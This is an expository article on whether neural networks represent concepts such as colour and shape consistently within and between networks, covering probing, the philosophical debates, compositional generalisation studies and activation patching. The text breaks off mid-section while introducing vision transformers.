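# Whether neural networks learn consistent, reusable representations of concepts such as colour and shape, and how this is tested

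## What would it mean for neural networks to share a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A unit adds up what reaches it and converts the sum into a single number, its activation. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels or words, the last gives the answer, and the layers between do the intermediate work. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values, measuring the network's errors on a set of examples, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce them. Whatever the network encodes about colour or shape is a by-product of this training, so researchers have to look for it afterwards.

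Take a network that receives pictures of coloured shapes. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but suppose that one layer here has only two, and that four pictures produce these activations:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of the units | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Red square | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| Green circle | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Green square | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

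The activation vector of the red circle is (5, 3), the list of numbers that the layer's units produce for that input. It is also a point in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. The sum of the two activations gives the colour and their difference gives the shape, but neither unit alone determines either property. Unit 1, for example, has the same activation for a red square as for a green circle. The layer has a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units represents each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts. Colour varies along the direction in which both units rise together, and shape along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. A property that a network encodes as a direction, or sometimes as a single unit, is called a feature.

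*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviewed the evidence for the popular view that each concept has its own unit, and found that evidence very weak. The units that researchers had matched to concepts often responded only weakly to them and did not play the concepts' role in the network's predictions.

### Consistent within a network, consistent between networks

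"Consistent" can mean two things here. The first is that a single network represents red the same way whatever is red. The network in the table does this, since changing a green shape to a red one adds 2 to both units for circles and squares alike. This code is factored, because colour and shape contribute separate parts that add up. The opposite is a conjunctive code, such as a layer of four units in which one is active only for red circles, one only for red squares, and the other two only for green circles and green squares. A network with that layer could name every picture correctly, but its patterns for a red circle and a red square would have nothing in common.

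A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off activation vectors, can reveal the difference. Suppose a probe is trained to tell red circles from green circles and then tested on squares. With the factored code, it works without further training because red still means a larger sum. With the conjunctive code, it does no better than chance, since the two units it relies on are inactive for every square.

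The other meaning concerns separate networks. Suppose a second network, trained from different random weights, gives (8, 0) for the red circle, (8, 4) for the red square, (4, 0) for the green circle and (4, 4) for the green square. Its unit 1 detects only colour, and no single unit in the first network corresponds to it. Yet the four points form the same figure as before, turned by 45 degrees, enlarged and moved. Whether the two networks represent red alike therefore depends on whether individual units have to match or only the arrangement of the points. Consistency in one sense doesn't guarantee consistency in the other. A network can be perfectly regular inside yet unlike any other network, and two networks can have exactly the same conjunctive code.

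### Four things that may be shared

At a minimum, two networks can share information about a concept. A probe can learn to read colour from either the factored or the conjunctive network if it is trained on examples of all four pictures. But the distances between pictures follow a different pattern in each network. In the factored network, the red circle lies 2.8 units from both the red square and the green circle, and 4 units from the green square. In the conjunctive network, every picture is equally far from every other, so the red circle is no closer to the red square than to the green square.

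The two factored networks share a pattern of distances, since every distance in the second is about 1.4 times its counterpart in the first. But they may not share features. Suppose that every red shape in the picture set is darker than every green one, and that one network responds to hue while the other responds only to brightness. The two could produce identical vectors for these pictures. Someone would have to test them on a different kind of picture, such as a pale red circle, to find out that the brightness network has no feature for red.

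Even if both networks encode hue in exactly the same way, they may use it differently. Suppose both have the layer in the table, but the next layer of one subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to name the shape, while the next layer of the other adds the two units to name the colour. Adding 2 to each unit turns the vector for a green circle, (3, 1), into the vector for a red circle, (5, 3). This intervention raises the result in the colour-naming network from 4 to 8 and changes its answer, but the result in the shape-naming network stays at 2. A probe would still find colour in the shape-naming network, even though the network doesn't use it to name shapes.

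Freiesleben makes this last requirement part of the definition. On his account, part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and removing or altering it also removes or alters the concept's function in the prediction. A probe can test only the first condition, so testing the second requires an intervention.

These four do not form a strict hierarchy. Two networks might encode red along a direction and use it identically, yet differ in the overall distances between their representations because one also separates thousands of textures that the other ignores. The coloured shapes are counterexamples to three tempting inferences, from readable information to a common geometry, from a common geometry to common features, and from common features to common use.

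### Is a concept a position in activation space?

Philosophers were arguing about which of these matters well before neural networks performed well on most tasks. Paul Churchland, whose 1989 book *A Neurocomputational Perspective* drew on the neural network models of its day, thought of a concept as a region of activation space around a typical pattern. McCauley (2013), in *Brainwork*, observes that many of the book's positions depend on this prototype model. On this view, two states are close in meaning when their activation vectors are close. The concept of red, for example, gets its content from lying near orange and far from green. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, note in the idea's favour that it explains why people largely agree in their judgements of similarity, why they recognise a word faster just after a related one, and why some members of a category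 seem more typical than others.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the view, which they called "state-space semantics", in 1992. Churchland had explained how two concepts can be alike within one space, but two people or two networks each have their own space. Fodor and Lepore argued that positions can be compared only if the two spaces are the same, which requires their dimensions to stand for the same properties. For example, the vector (5, 3) in one network can't be compared with (5, 3) in another unless the axes mean the same thing. But the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning, so in their words this is "just the old semantic identity problem back again". They also thought that the view led to holism, the doctrine that the content of each thought depends on that of all the thinker's other thoughts, and that holism would make communication and scientific progress impossible.

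Laakso and Cottrell accepted that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, but argued that these relations can be compared between networks. They proposed ignoring the axes and comparing only the distances between points, so that two states represent the same thing if they occupy the same place in the same pattern of distances. The comparison then doesn't depend on the number of units or on what any unit stands for. They supported the proposal with results from small networks that named colours. By this standard, the two factored networks above represent red identically. Churchland considered the method a decisive answer, provided that we ask for similar content rather than identical content.

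According to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that similarity between spaces can be measured, but that it may not be similarity of meaning. For example, one person might place dogs low on size and in the middle on speed, while another places them low on usefulness and in the middle on furriness. Dogs would have the same position in both spaces, even though the two people think of them differently. The same could happen with colours if one network responds to hue and another to brightness.

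The same paper reports a case of this. The experimenters trained networks on pictures in which a single pixel indicated the category, and the networks came to depend on that pixel. The experimenters then compared the networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region that responds to objects. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two systems' tables of distances between stimuli. When they had chosen the pixel so that its pattern of distances correlated with that of the monkeys' responses, the networks scored as well as networks with ordinary training on natural images. When they removed the pixel, the score fell sharply. It seems very unlikely that the monkeys were also relying on a pixel, so the high score probably did not reflect a shared feature.

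So the objection holds against comparisons based on distances alone. It has less force against a comparison that also includes what each direction responds to, because an experimenter can find that out without assuming any sameness of meaning, by varying hue while holding brightness fixed and recording which activations change. This approach faces a further difficulty, which Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose that a state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in bad light. We need to explain why the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, rather than representing dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never being wrong. The same problem applies to a direction that responds to red things, and to orange things at dusk.

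In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to recent claims that large models are converging on one representation of reality. They argue that agreement between models cannot determine what the models represent, because two systems can share a structure while it remains open which of several correlated things that structure is about. They turn to theories that tie content to function, particularly that of the philosopher Nicholas Shea. In his theory, a state's content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, and functions can come from learning as well as from evolution. If that is right, the relevant evidence would show which parts of a network carry the content and how they contribute to the network's successes and failures. This may not solve the disjunction problem, but it makes part of it testable.

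Agreement in distances would therefore favour Churchland if it persists when the test pictures separate correlated properties, for example by including dark greens and pale reds. If it disappears, the result would favour Fodor and Lepore.

### Must the same part recur in every thought of red?

Another dispute was about consistency within one system. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind, at the level of its thoughts, could not be a network of the kind described here. They started from what they called systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They bet that gaps in this ability are uncommon in animals without language too, though they allowed for exceptions such as the shape of a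 predator. An animal would have such a gap if it could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger. The only explanation they could see for systematicity was that the two thoughts in each pair "must be made of the same parts".

Fodor and Pylyshyn meant that a complex representation literally contains its parts. When a machine writes "A and B" on a tape, the tape contains an "A" that a rule can find and operate on. In a network, a node that stands for "A and B" may excite another that stands for "A", but the second node is not part of the first, and the labels a researcher gives the nodes don't affect what the network does. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that spreading a representation over many units doesn't change this. The parts of a distributed pattern are the activations of single units, but a constituent must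 itself mean something, and mean approximately the same thing wherever it occurs. "Is a red square" entails "is red" because "red" means approximately the same thing in both. They also required that the system behave as it does because of this structure.

Whether the factored code in the table meets the demand depends on how strictly one defines a part. The vector (5, 3) does not contain a token of "red" in the way the tape contains an "A", and it could be split into two addends in any number of ways, so a strict reader will say that it has no part for "red". But red makes the same contribution to the vector for circles and squares, and the network that names colours uses that contribution to produce its answer. A more lenient reader will say that this contribution does everything Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted parts for, at least when there is only one object in the picture.

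The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that their argument applied only to networks with a node for each concept. He held that distributed patterns also have constituents, but in a looser sense. He used a method Pylyshyn had suggested in debate: to find a network's representation of coffee, take its pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract its pattern for a cup without. The remainder includes features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee as it is in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, gives a different result. A constituent in a network therefore includes some of its context, unlike a symbol on a tape, whose context lies outside it. Smolensky thought the different representations of coffee still bear enough of a family resemblance to explain why a network can treat them alike.

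For colour, we subtract the pattern for a green circle from the pattern for a red circle, then do the same with squares. In the table, both give (2, 2). Smolensky would expect something more like (2, 2) for circles and (2.3, 1.6) for squares. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since Fodor and Pylyshyn asked only for approximately the same contribution and allowed for idioms, such as "kicked the bucket", in which the words contribute something else. They still disagree with Smolensky about whether a resemblance can guarantee systematic abilities or only make them likely.

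The most telling test is whether a network can handle a combination kept out of its training, such as green square. If it can, and the same vector turns any shape red in both its activations and its answers, then it has the recurring part that Fodor and Pylyshyn required. They would not have counted this as a defeat, because they had already granted that a network can implement a system of symbols, and the symbols would then explain the thinking. If the network handles new combinations even though its patterns for red vary with the shape, Smolensky's looser constituents explain its success. A network that names every combination it has met but fails on the green square is the kind of system Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind when they compared learning without constituents to memorising a phrase book, in which a person can learn any one entry without learning the rest.

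## Does a network represent red the same way whatever is red?

Researchers usually look for a concept inside a network by training a probe. They run labelled pictures through the network without changing its weights, and record one layer's activation vector for each picture. They then train the probe to predict the label from the vector, and measure its accuracy on pictures it was not trained on. Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so it can detect colour only if colour varies along some direction in activation space.

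Suppose that such a probe tells red from green with 99 per cent accuracy. It doesn't follow that the network represents red the same way each time, and even the claim that it represents red at all needs further checking.

### Why an accurate probe proves little

A probe is itself trained, so with enough flexibility and enough examples it can learn almost any labelling of the inputs, as long as the layer keeps those inputs distinct. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check on this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. Because the random labels don't depend on grammar,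 a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real labels may therefore come from its greater capacity to learn any labels it is given. The first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but 5.4 points lower selectivity, perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

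Two papers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising a probe for memorising, and argues that when a simple probe does worse on one representation than on another, the information may be present but less accessible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained language model with one that had random weights. Success at memorising therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the two.

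A control task is a poor test of whether a code is factored or conjunctive. The four pictures of red and green circles and squares can be sorted into two classes in 16 ways. A linear probe can learn all 16 from a conjunctive code and 14 from a factored code in two dimensions, where no straight line separates the red circle and green square from the other two pictures. With either code, the probe learns colour perfectly and also learns most of the arbitrary labellings.

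Another control keeps the labels but randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of social scenes to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found apparent responses. The paper describes a similar result with BERT, a language model, after all its weights were set at random. A simple probe on BERT's activations still predicted, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its information, so decoding a property with a probe does not prove that the network has computed it.

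Training usually improves probe accuracy. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applied linear probes to copies of a language model saved at successive stages of training. Across 164 distinctions, median accuracy rose from 0.65 on an untrained network to 0.998 on the first saved copy. It barely changed after that, so it could not be used to rank the later copies or the layers within them. A low score is also hard to interpret. The consensus, as *Excess Separability* (2026) puts it, is that a low score means only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

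### Training on circles, testing on squares

The better test of consistency is to train a probe to tell red from green using only circles, then test it on squares. The simplest way to build the probe is to subtract the green circle's vector from the red circle's. In the table below, the first number of the factored code represents colour and the second represents shape. The subtraction gives (2, 0) in the factored code and (1, 0, −1, 0) in the conjunctive code. The probe scores a picture by multiplying each number in the picture's vector by the matching number in this difference and adding the products. A positive score means red and a negative one means green.

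| Picture | Factored code | Score | Conjunctive code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Green circle | (−1, 1) | −2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Red square | (1, −1) | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Green square | (−1, −1) | −2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The readout works on squares in the factored code but gives zero for both squares in the conjunctive code. A probe trained on all four pictures would not reveal this difference, because in the conjunctive code it could learn the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), which give 1 for both red pictures and −1 for both green ones.

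Real codes may fall between these two. How well the readout transfers from circles to squares depends on the angle between the change from green circle to red circle and the change from green square to red square. If the changes are parallel, the readout separates red from green as widely for squares as for circles. At 60 degrees it separates them half as widely, and at 90 degrees, as in the conjunctive code, not at all. The slightly different reds that Smolensky would expect, (2, 2) for circles and (2.3, 1.6) for squares, are only about ten degrees apart, so a readout for one would work well for the other. Passing the test therefore rules out codes in which the parts are unrelated, but it doesn't prove that exactly the same part recurs.

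The answers are reversed beyond 90 degrees. Neuroscientists, who call the test cross-condition generalisation performance, have found this in the human hippocampus. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned to tell from brain recordings whether a person's own position was on the left or the right of a screen. It then got 73 per cent right for the position of the prey the person had chosen to chase, but only 32 per cent for the prey not chosen. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the code for the unchosen prey resembled the code for the person's own position, but with left and right swapped.

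Most such experiments exclude the held-out combination only from the probe's training data. The network itself may have been trained on many green squares. Excluding them from the network's training data as well would make the test harder, but this is impractical for networks trained on images from the web.

### Ovals, rectangles and fuzzy outlines

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used the held-out test to try to turn Fodor's requirements for concepts into experiments. They made pictures in 18 classes, each with a nonsense name such as "dax" and 1,000 training examples. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (oval, rectangle or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy).

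Lovering and Pavlick fed the pictures to five encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. Three were already trained. One of these had learned to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, and the other two came from CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The remaining two encoders started from random weights and learned to classify the new pictures. On top of each encoder, they trained one linear classifier to name the class and others to detect each property.

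The researchers first tested grounding, which means that the names depend on the right visual features. They rendered the same scene in every combination of layout, shape and stroke, keeping positions and sizes fixed, and checked whether the predicted name changed when it should. The encoders were right about 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell when each class had a typical colour during training. With 99 per cent of each class in its own colour, the pretrained encoders got about 75 per cent right on test pictures that broke the link between colour and class, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. Even when colour predicted the class perfectly in training, they relied on shape about half the time.

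This fall is a weak argument against stable concepts, as Lovering and Pavlick point out. If nearly every dax is red, redness is good evidence that something is a dax, and a program that explicitly manipulates symbols could make the same mistake.

For the held-out test, they trained a layout detector on three classes that differed only in layout, such as clean ovals in each of the three layouts, and then tested it on other classes, such as rectangles and polygons. Accuracy was above 99 per cent on the training classes and around 75 per cent on the others, where guessing would give 33 per cent for layout or shape and 50 per cent for stroke. Accuracy on held-out classes was higher when they trained on 15 classes and tested on the remaining three. This makes sense because many directions separate vertical ovals from horizontal ones, and adding rectangles to the training set rules out some of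 those that depend on peculiarities of ovals. The result is incompatible with a purely conjunctive code, which would give chance accuracy on the held-out classes.

They tested modularity by checking whether they could remove one property and leave the others intact. They used linear erasure, which finds a direction that separates the values of a property, then gives every activation vector the same value along that direction. In the factored code above, erasing colour sets the first number to zero. Both circles become (0, 1) and both squares (0, −1), which removes colour and keeps shape. In the conjunctive code, erasing the direction learned from circles moves both circles to (½, 0, ½, 0) but leaves the squares unchanged, so their colours are still perfectly readable. If the experimenter had learned the direction from all four pictures, erasure would have succeeded in the conjunctive code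 too, because no linear probe could recover colour and shape would survive. Like probing, erasure therefore tests consistency best when the experimenter tries it on combinations left out of the training.

Lovering and Pavlick erased one property at a time, and the encoders largely passed the test. Detectors for the erased property fell to about chance on held-out classes, while detectors for the other two mostly stayed above 75 per cent, the pass mark they had set. When the training data came from a single slice, erasing one property sometimes damaged another.

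All five encoders failed the last test, which was causal. Erasing layout should have left the classifier unable to distinguish two classes that differ only in layout, but it still distinguished them far better than chance. Further rounds of erasure made the classifier worse at everything, including identifying properties that the erasure should not have affected.

One possible explanation is that the vectors encode "oval" and "horizontal" separately and also encode their combination, and that the naming classifier reads the combination. Another is that the erasure was incomplete. It removed only the most prominent direction, could remove only linear information, and acted only on the encoder's output. The experimenters also looked for a connection between properties and classes in earlier layers. The properties became readable in earlier layers than the classes did, and the overall error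 rates were close to those expected if property errors caused class errors. But for most encoders, the property detectors and the class classifier were wrong about different pictures until the final layer. Later causal methods can intervene more precisely.

### Do fifty objects share one set of colours?

Colour was only a distraction in those experiments. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, studied it directly in five networks trained to recognise objects: AlexNet, VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Taylor and Xu showed the networks pictures of 50 objects, each in the same 12 colours, matched for brightness and saturation so that only hue varied. Every object also appeared as a plain silhouette.

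For each object, the researchers took the 12 activation vectors from one layer, one per colour, and correlated all 66 pairs. The resulting list shows how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of colours on, say, a top hat. They then correlated the lists for every pair of objects, such as the top hat and the necklace. If the layer represents colour independently of form, red should be as close to orange on a hat as on a necklace, and the lists should match.

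In early layers the lists matched closely. In the middle and late layers of all five networks they diverged, so the pattern of similarities among colours depended on the object. They also diverged for silhouettes, and even for 12 tilted bars, which have no texture and belong to no familiar category. The match declined at least as steeply in a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which breaks the link between objects and their typical colours, such as bananas and yellow. In untrained networks it declined only slightly. Learning to classify objects therefore seems to produce most of the effect, whether or not the objects have typical colours.

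A weakening colour signal, which would be easily distorted, did not explain the mismatch either. Untrained networks had the smallest distances between the colours of an object, yet their lists matched better than those of trained networks.

In a strictly factored code, subtracting the vector for a green hat from the vector for a red hat cancels the object's part, so the distance from red to green is the same for every object. Taylor and Xu found the same decline in agreement when they used such distances instead of correlations between colours, so the late layers are not strictly factored. Agreement in the early layers does not prove that their colour code is reusable, because two objects may have identical patterns of distances among their colours but represent those colours along different directions. A probe trained on one object would then fail on the other. For example, each unit in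 a first layer responds to a small patch of the image, so a small object and a large one must activate partly different units. Even if the patterns in a late layer differ between objects, a probe might still tell red from green on most of them, because the direction that separates the two colours only has to be roughly the same across objects.

### Must reusable parts add up?

These measurements put real networks somewhere between the two ideal codes. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead assumed that the held-out test succeeds perfectly and asked what the code must then be like.

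One proposal sets three requirements for a fixed encoder with a linear readout that reports every property of a picture at once. The readout is trained on a permitted subset of the combinations of properties. Divisibility requires every combination to have some point in activation space that the readout would assign to it; if no point counted as both green and square, the readout could never classify a green square correctly. Transferability requires a readout trained on any permitted subset to classify all the combinations correctly. Stability requires readouts trained on different permitted subsets to give the same probabilities, so leaving out green squares rather than red circles would not change the probability the readout gives that a picture is red.

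From these they prove that the vector for a picture must be a sum of parts, one for each property:

vector = part for its colour + part for its shape + …

They also prove that changing the colour must move the vector at right angles to any movement caused by changing the shape, which adds a condition to the factored code. Under the same assumptions, a factored code that meets this condition is also enough for success.

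The assumptions are that each property has two values and that the readout is linear and learns by gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains most networks. Training must also use the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probabilities for correct labels. The permitted training subsets are either all those with one more than half of the combinations, or all those made up of one combination and every other that differs from it in exactly one property. With only colour and shape, both rules mean training on any three of the four pictures and holding out the fourth.

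The proof uses the known result that, in this kind of training, if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Examples further away don't affect it. The probabilities can stay the same whichever picture is missing only if every training picture is among the nearest. All the red pictures are then equally far from the boundary, so changing a picture's shape doesn't change its colour score. The sum of parts and the right angles follow from this.

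An example shows why the right angles matter. Suppose a skewed code represents the red circle as (2, 1), the red square as (0, −1), the green circle as (0, 1) and the green square as (−2, −1). Red adds (2, 0) to either shape, so the code is perfectly factored, and a probe trained on all four pictures classifies them all correctly. If the red square is held out of training, the widest-margin boundary runs halfway between the red circle and the green circle, where the first number is 1. The red square's first number is 0, so the probe classifies it as green. This happens because changing a square into a circle adds (2, 2), which is partly a movement in the direction of red.

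So a probe can fail on a held-out combination even if red makes exactly the same contribution every time. Some of the errors in Lovering and Pavlick's single-slice test could have this cause. A better readout would avoid this failure, because in any factored code the representation of the missing picture can be calculated from the other three. Here, red circle plus green square minus green circle gives (2, 1) + (−2, −1) − (0, 1) = (0, −1). *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives a general result: if the features are linearly factored, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough for perfect generalisation. The right angles are therefore needed for the standard training method to find a readout that carries over, but not for red itself to be reusable, and the word "requires" in the title of Uselis and colleagues' paper is best read as applying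 to that training method.

Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that stability is an idealisation, and that their theorem assumes only the readout is retrained, whereas in practice the encoder is trained once, on a single dataset. A network could do well on most new combinations with much less structure in its representations than the theorem requires.

They also measured how well a picture's vector can be reproduced by adding one part for each of its properties, such as colour and shape. They tested encoders from CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned pictures, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. The test pictures came from collections that vary several properties systematically, such as dSprites, which varies the shape, colour, size, orientation and position of a simple figure. To estimate the part for red, they averaged the vectors of all the red pictures and subtracted the average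 of the whole collection. They then added up the estimated parts for each picture and calculated how much of the variation between vectors the sums reproduced.

A perfectly factored code would score 1. The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and each beat the baseline on every collection. These scores are somewhat inflated because the calculation ignores directions the probes don't use. The angles were closer to the ideal. On a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is parallel, changes in different properties averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Changes in the same property averaged about 0.54, so they were related but far from parallel.

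Probes trained on a tenth of the combinations were more accurate on new combinations when the encoder had a more factored code. This relationship held in all three collections and over a wide range of training fractions, and an untrained encoder scored low on both factoring and accuracy. However, this is only a correlation across encoders. Some common cause might make an encoder's code more factored and its probes more accurate, and nobody tested whether making a code more factored raises accuracy.

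### Could the same output hide a fractured code?

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good performance is a sign that a network's internal representations are well organised. They suspect that conventional training tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. A network with one mechanism for red circles and another for red squares would have a fractured representation of red, even if it named the colour reliably. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

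Their main evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so the experimenters could see what every hidden unit computed.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose parents for the next generation from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. One series of choices produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of the skull network, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by conventional gradient descent to reproduce the same picture, and the two skulls look identical.

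The two networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, the left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and particular units correspond to the outline, the eyes or the mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns through all 12 layers before the output, and the symmetry appears only in the finished picture. When the experimenters varied single weights, they could open the mouth or make the skull wink in the bred network, but in the trained network the changes smeared the picture with no apparent logic. They think the bred network's history explains the difference, because symmetry arose among the skull's ancestors long before the skull itself, and everything later was built on it.

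A distributed representation can look disordered unit by unit and still be orderly along other directions, so one objection is that Kumar and colleagues looked along the wrong axes. In response, they show the directions of greatest variation instead of single units. They also shift many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. This seems a good answer to the objection for these networks.

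The objection about scale is more serious. A general concept of symmetry is of little use to a network that learns to draw only one skull. But a network trained on millions of pictures, in which the same colours recur on many shapes, may work better with a single mechanism for each colour. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and suggest training networks on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether the fragments merge.

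Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models doesn't settle whether those models reuse one representation of a concept. The language model GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor, GPT-4, didn't make this mistake. This could mean that the separate ways of adding had merged, or merely that more training data had hidden the split between them, and behaviour alone can't show which. The image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These are a handful of trials on models that are now well out of date. Kumar and colleagues' fallback argument is that data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, so fractured representations are most likely to survive there.

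Later experiments suggest that gradient descent does not always produce fractured representations. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and trained it again. Some of its units now developed symmetrical patterns. The researchers also got more orderly networks by removing units that duplicated others, but only at certain depths, which differed from picture to picture. They judged a network by the share of its weights that they could alter without making the picture unrecognisable. Networks thinned by three standard methods scored zero on this measure, while theirs scored above zero on a skull, a butterfly and an apple. But training never produced networks as orderly as the originals.

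Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They added a second network to compress the first one's activations, and penalised the first network when the compression failed. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. To test whether regularity is useful, they used division in modular arithmetic, where a network often memorises its training examples long before it can solve the rest. In one run without the penalty, the network learned the examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. Adding the penalty cut the typical number of steps needed to generalise about twelvefold. This is better evidence than the pictures because it tests the network on problems outside its training set, though arithmetic with 97 numbers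 is very different from processing photographs.

Uselis and colleagues tested their probes on combinations missing from the probes' training. The probes did better on trained encoders than on an untrained one, so the trained encoders' codes for colour and shape can't consist entirely of unrelated fragments. This partial order doesn't rule out the fractured hypothesis, though, because they measured only each encoder's final output vectors. The trained skull network also had an orderly output, but the layers that produced it were disordered. An encoder could likewise compute much the same representation of red in two separate ways, one for circles and one for squares. To find out whether it does, one would have to intervene in the earlier layers and see whether changing how the encoder computes red for circles also changes its representation of red for squares.

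## Does the network use the representation that a probe finds?

A layer can hold information that the rest of the network does not use. The next layer responds only to certain combinations of the activations it receives, so a change that leaves those combinations unchanged does not affect the output. This is why colour does not affect the output of the shape-naming network described earlier.

To find out whether a network uses colour, an experimenter must change only the colour in its activations. The usual method is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two pictures, a base and a source. While the network processes the base, the experimenter replaces part of its activation vector with the same part of the source's vector, then lets the remaining layers run. For example, in the factored code, the first number represents colour and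 the second represents shape. If the base is a green square, (−1, −1), and the source is a red circle, (1, 1), copying the first number gives (1, −1), the vector for a red square. A network that uses this number for colour should now identify the colour as red and the shape as still a square. If the colour answer stays the same, the network might not use that part of the vector. If the shape answer changes as well, the copied part carried more than colour.

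### Searching for the colour part

In a distributed representation, no single unit encodes the colour, so the experimenter first has to find the part to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds that part by learning a rotation of the axes of activation space. In the two-unit network whose sum gives the colour and whose difference gives the shape, rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts colour on one axis and shape on the other. Copying the red circle's colour coordinate into the green square's vector, (1, 3), and rotating the axes back gives (3, 5), the vector for a red square.

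In a real network, gradient descent finds the rotation. Each step rotates the base and source vectors, copies some coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answer closer to the one that would be right if only the colour had changed. The network's own weights stay fixed. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to copy and which ones. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer.

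### Are two objects the same?

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) applied this search to vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and keep a separate activation vector for each patch at every layer. An operation called attention passes information between patches.

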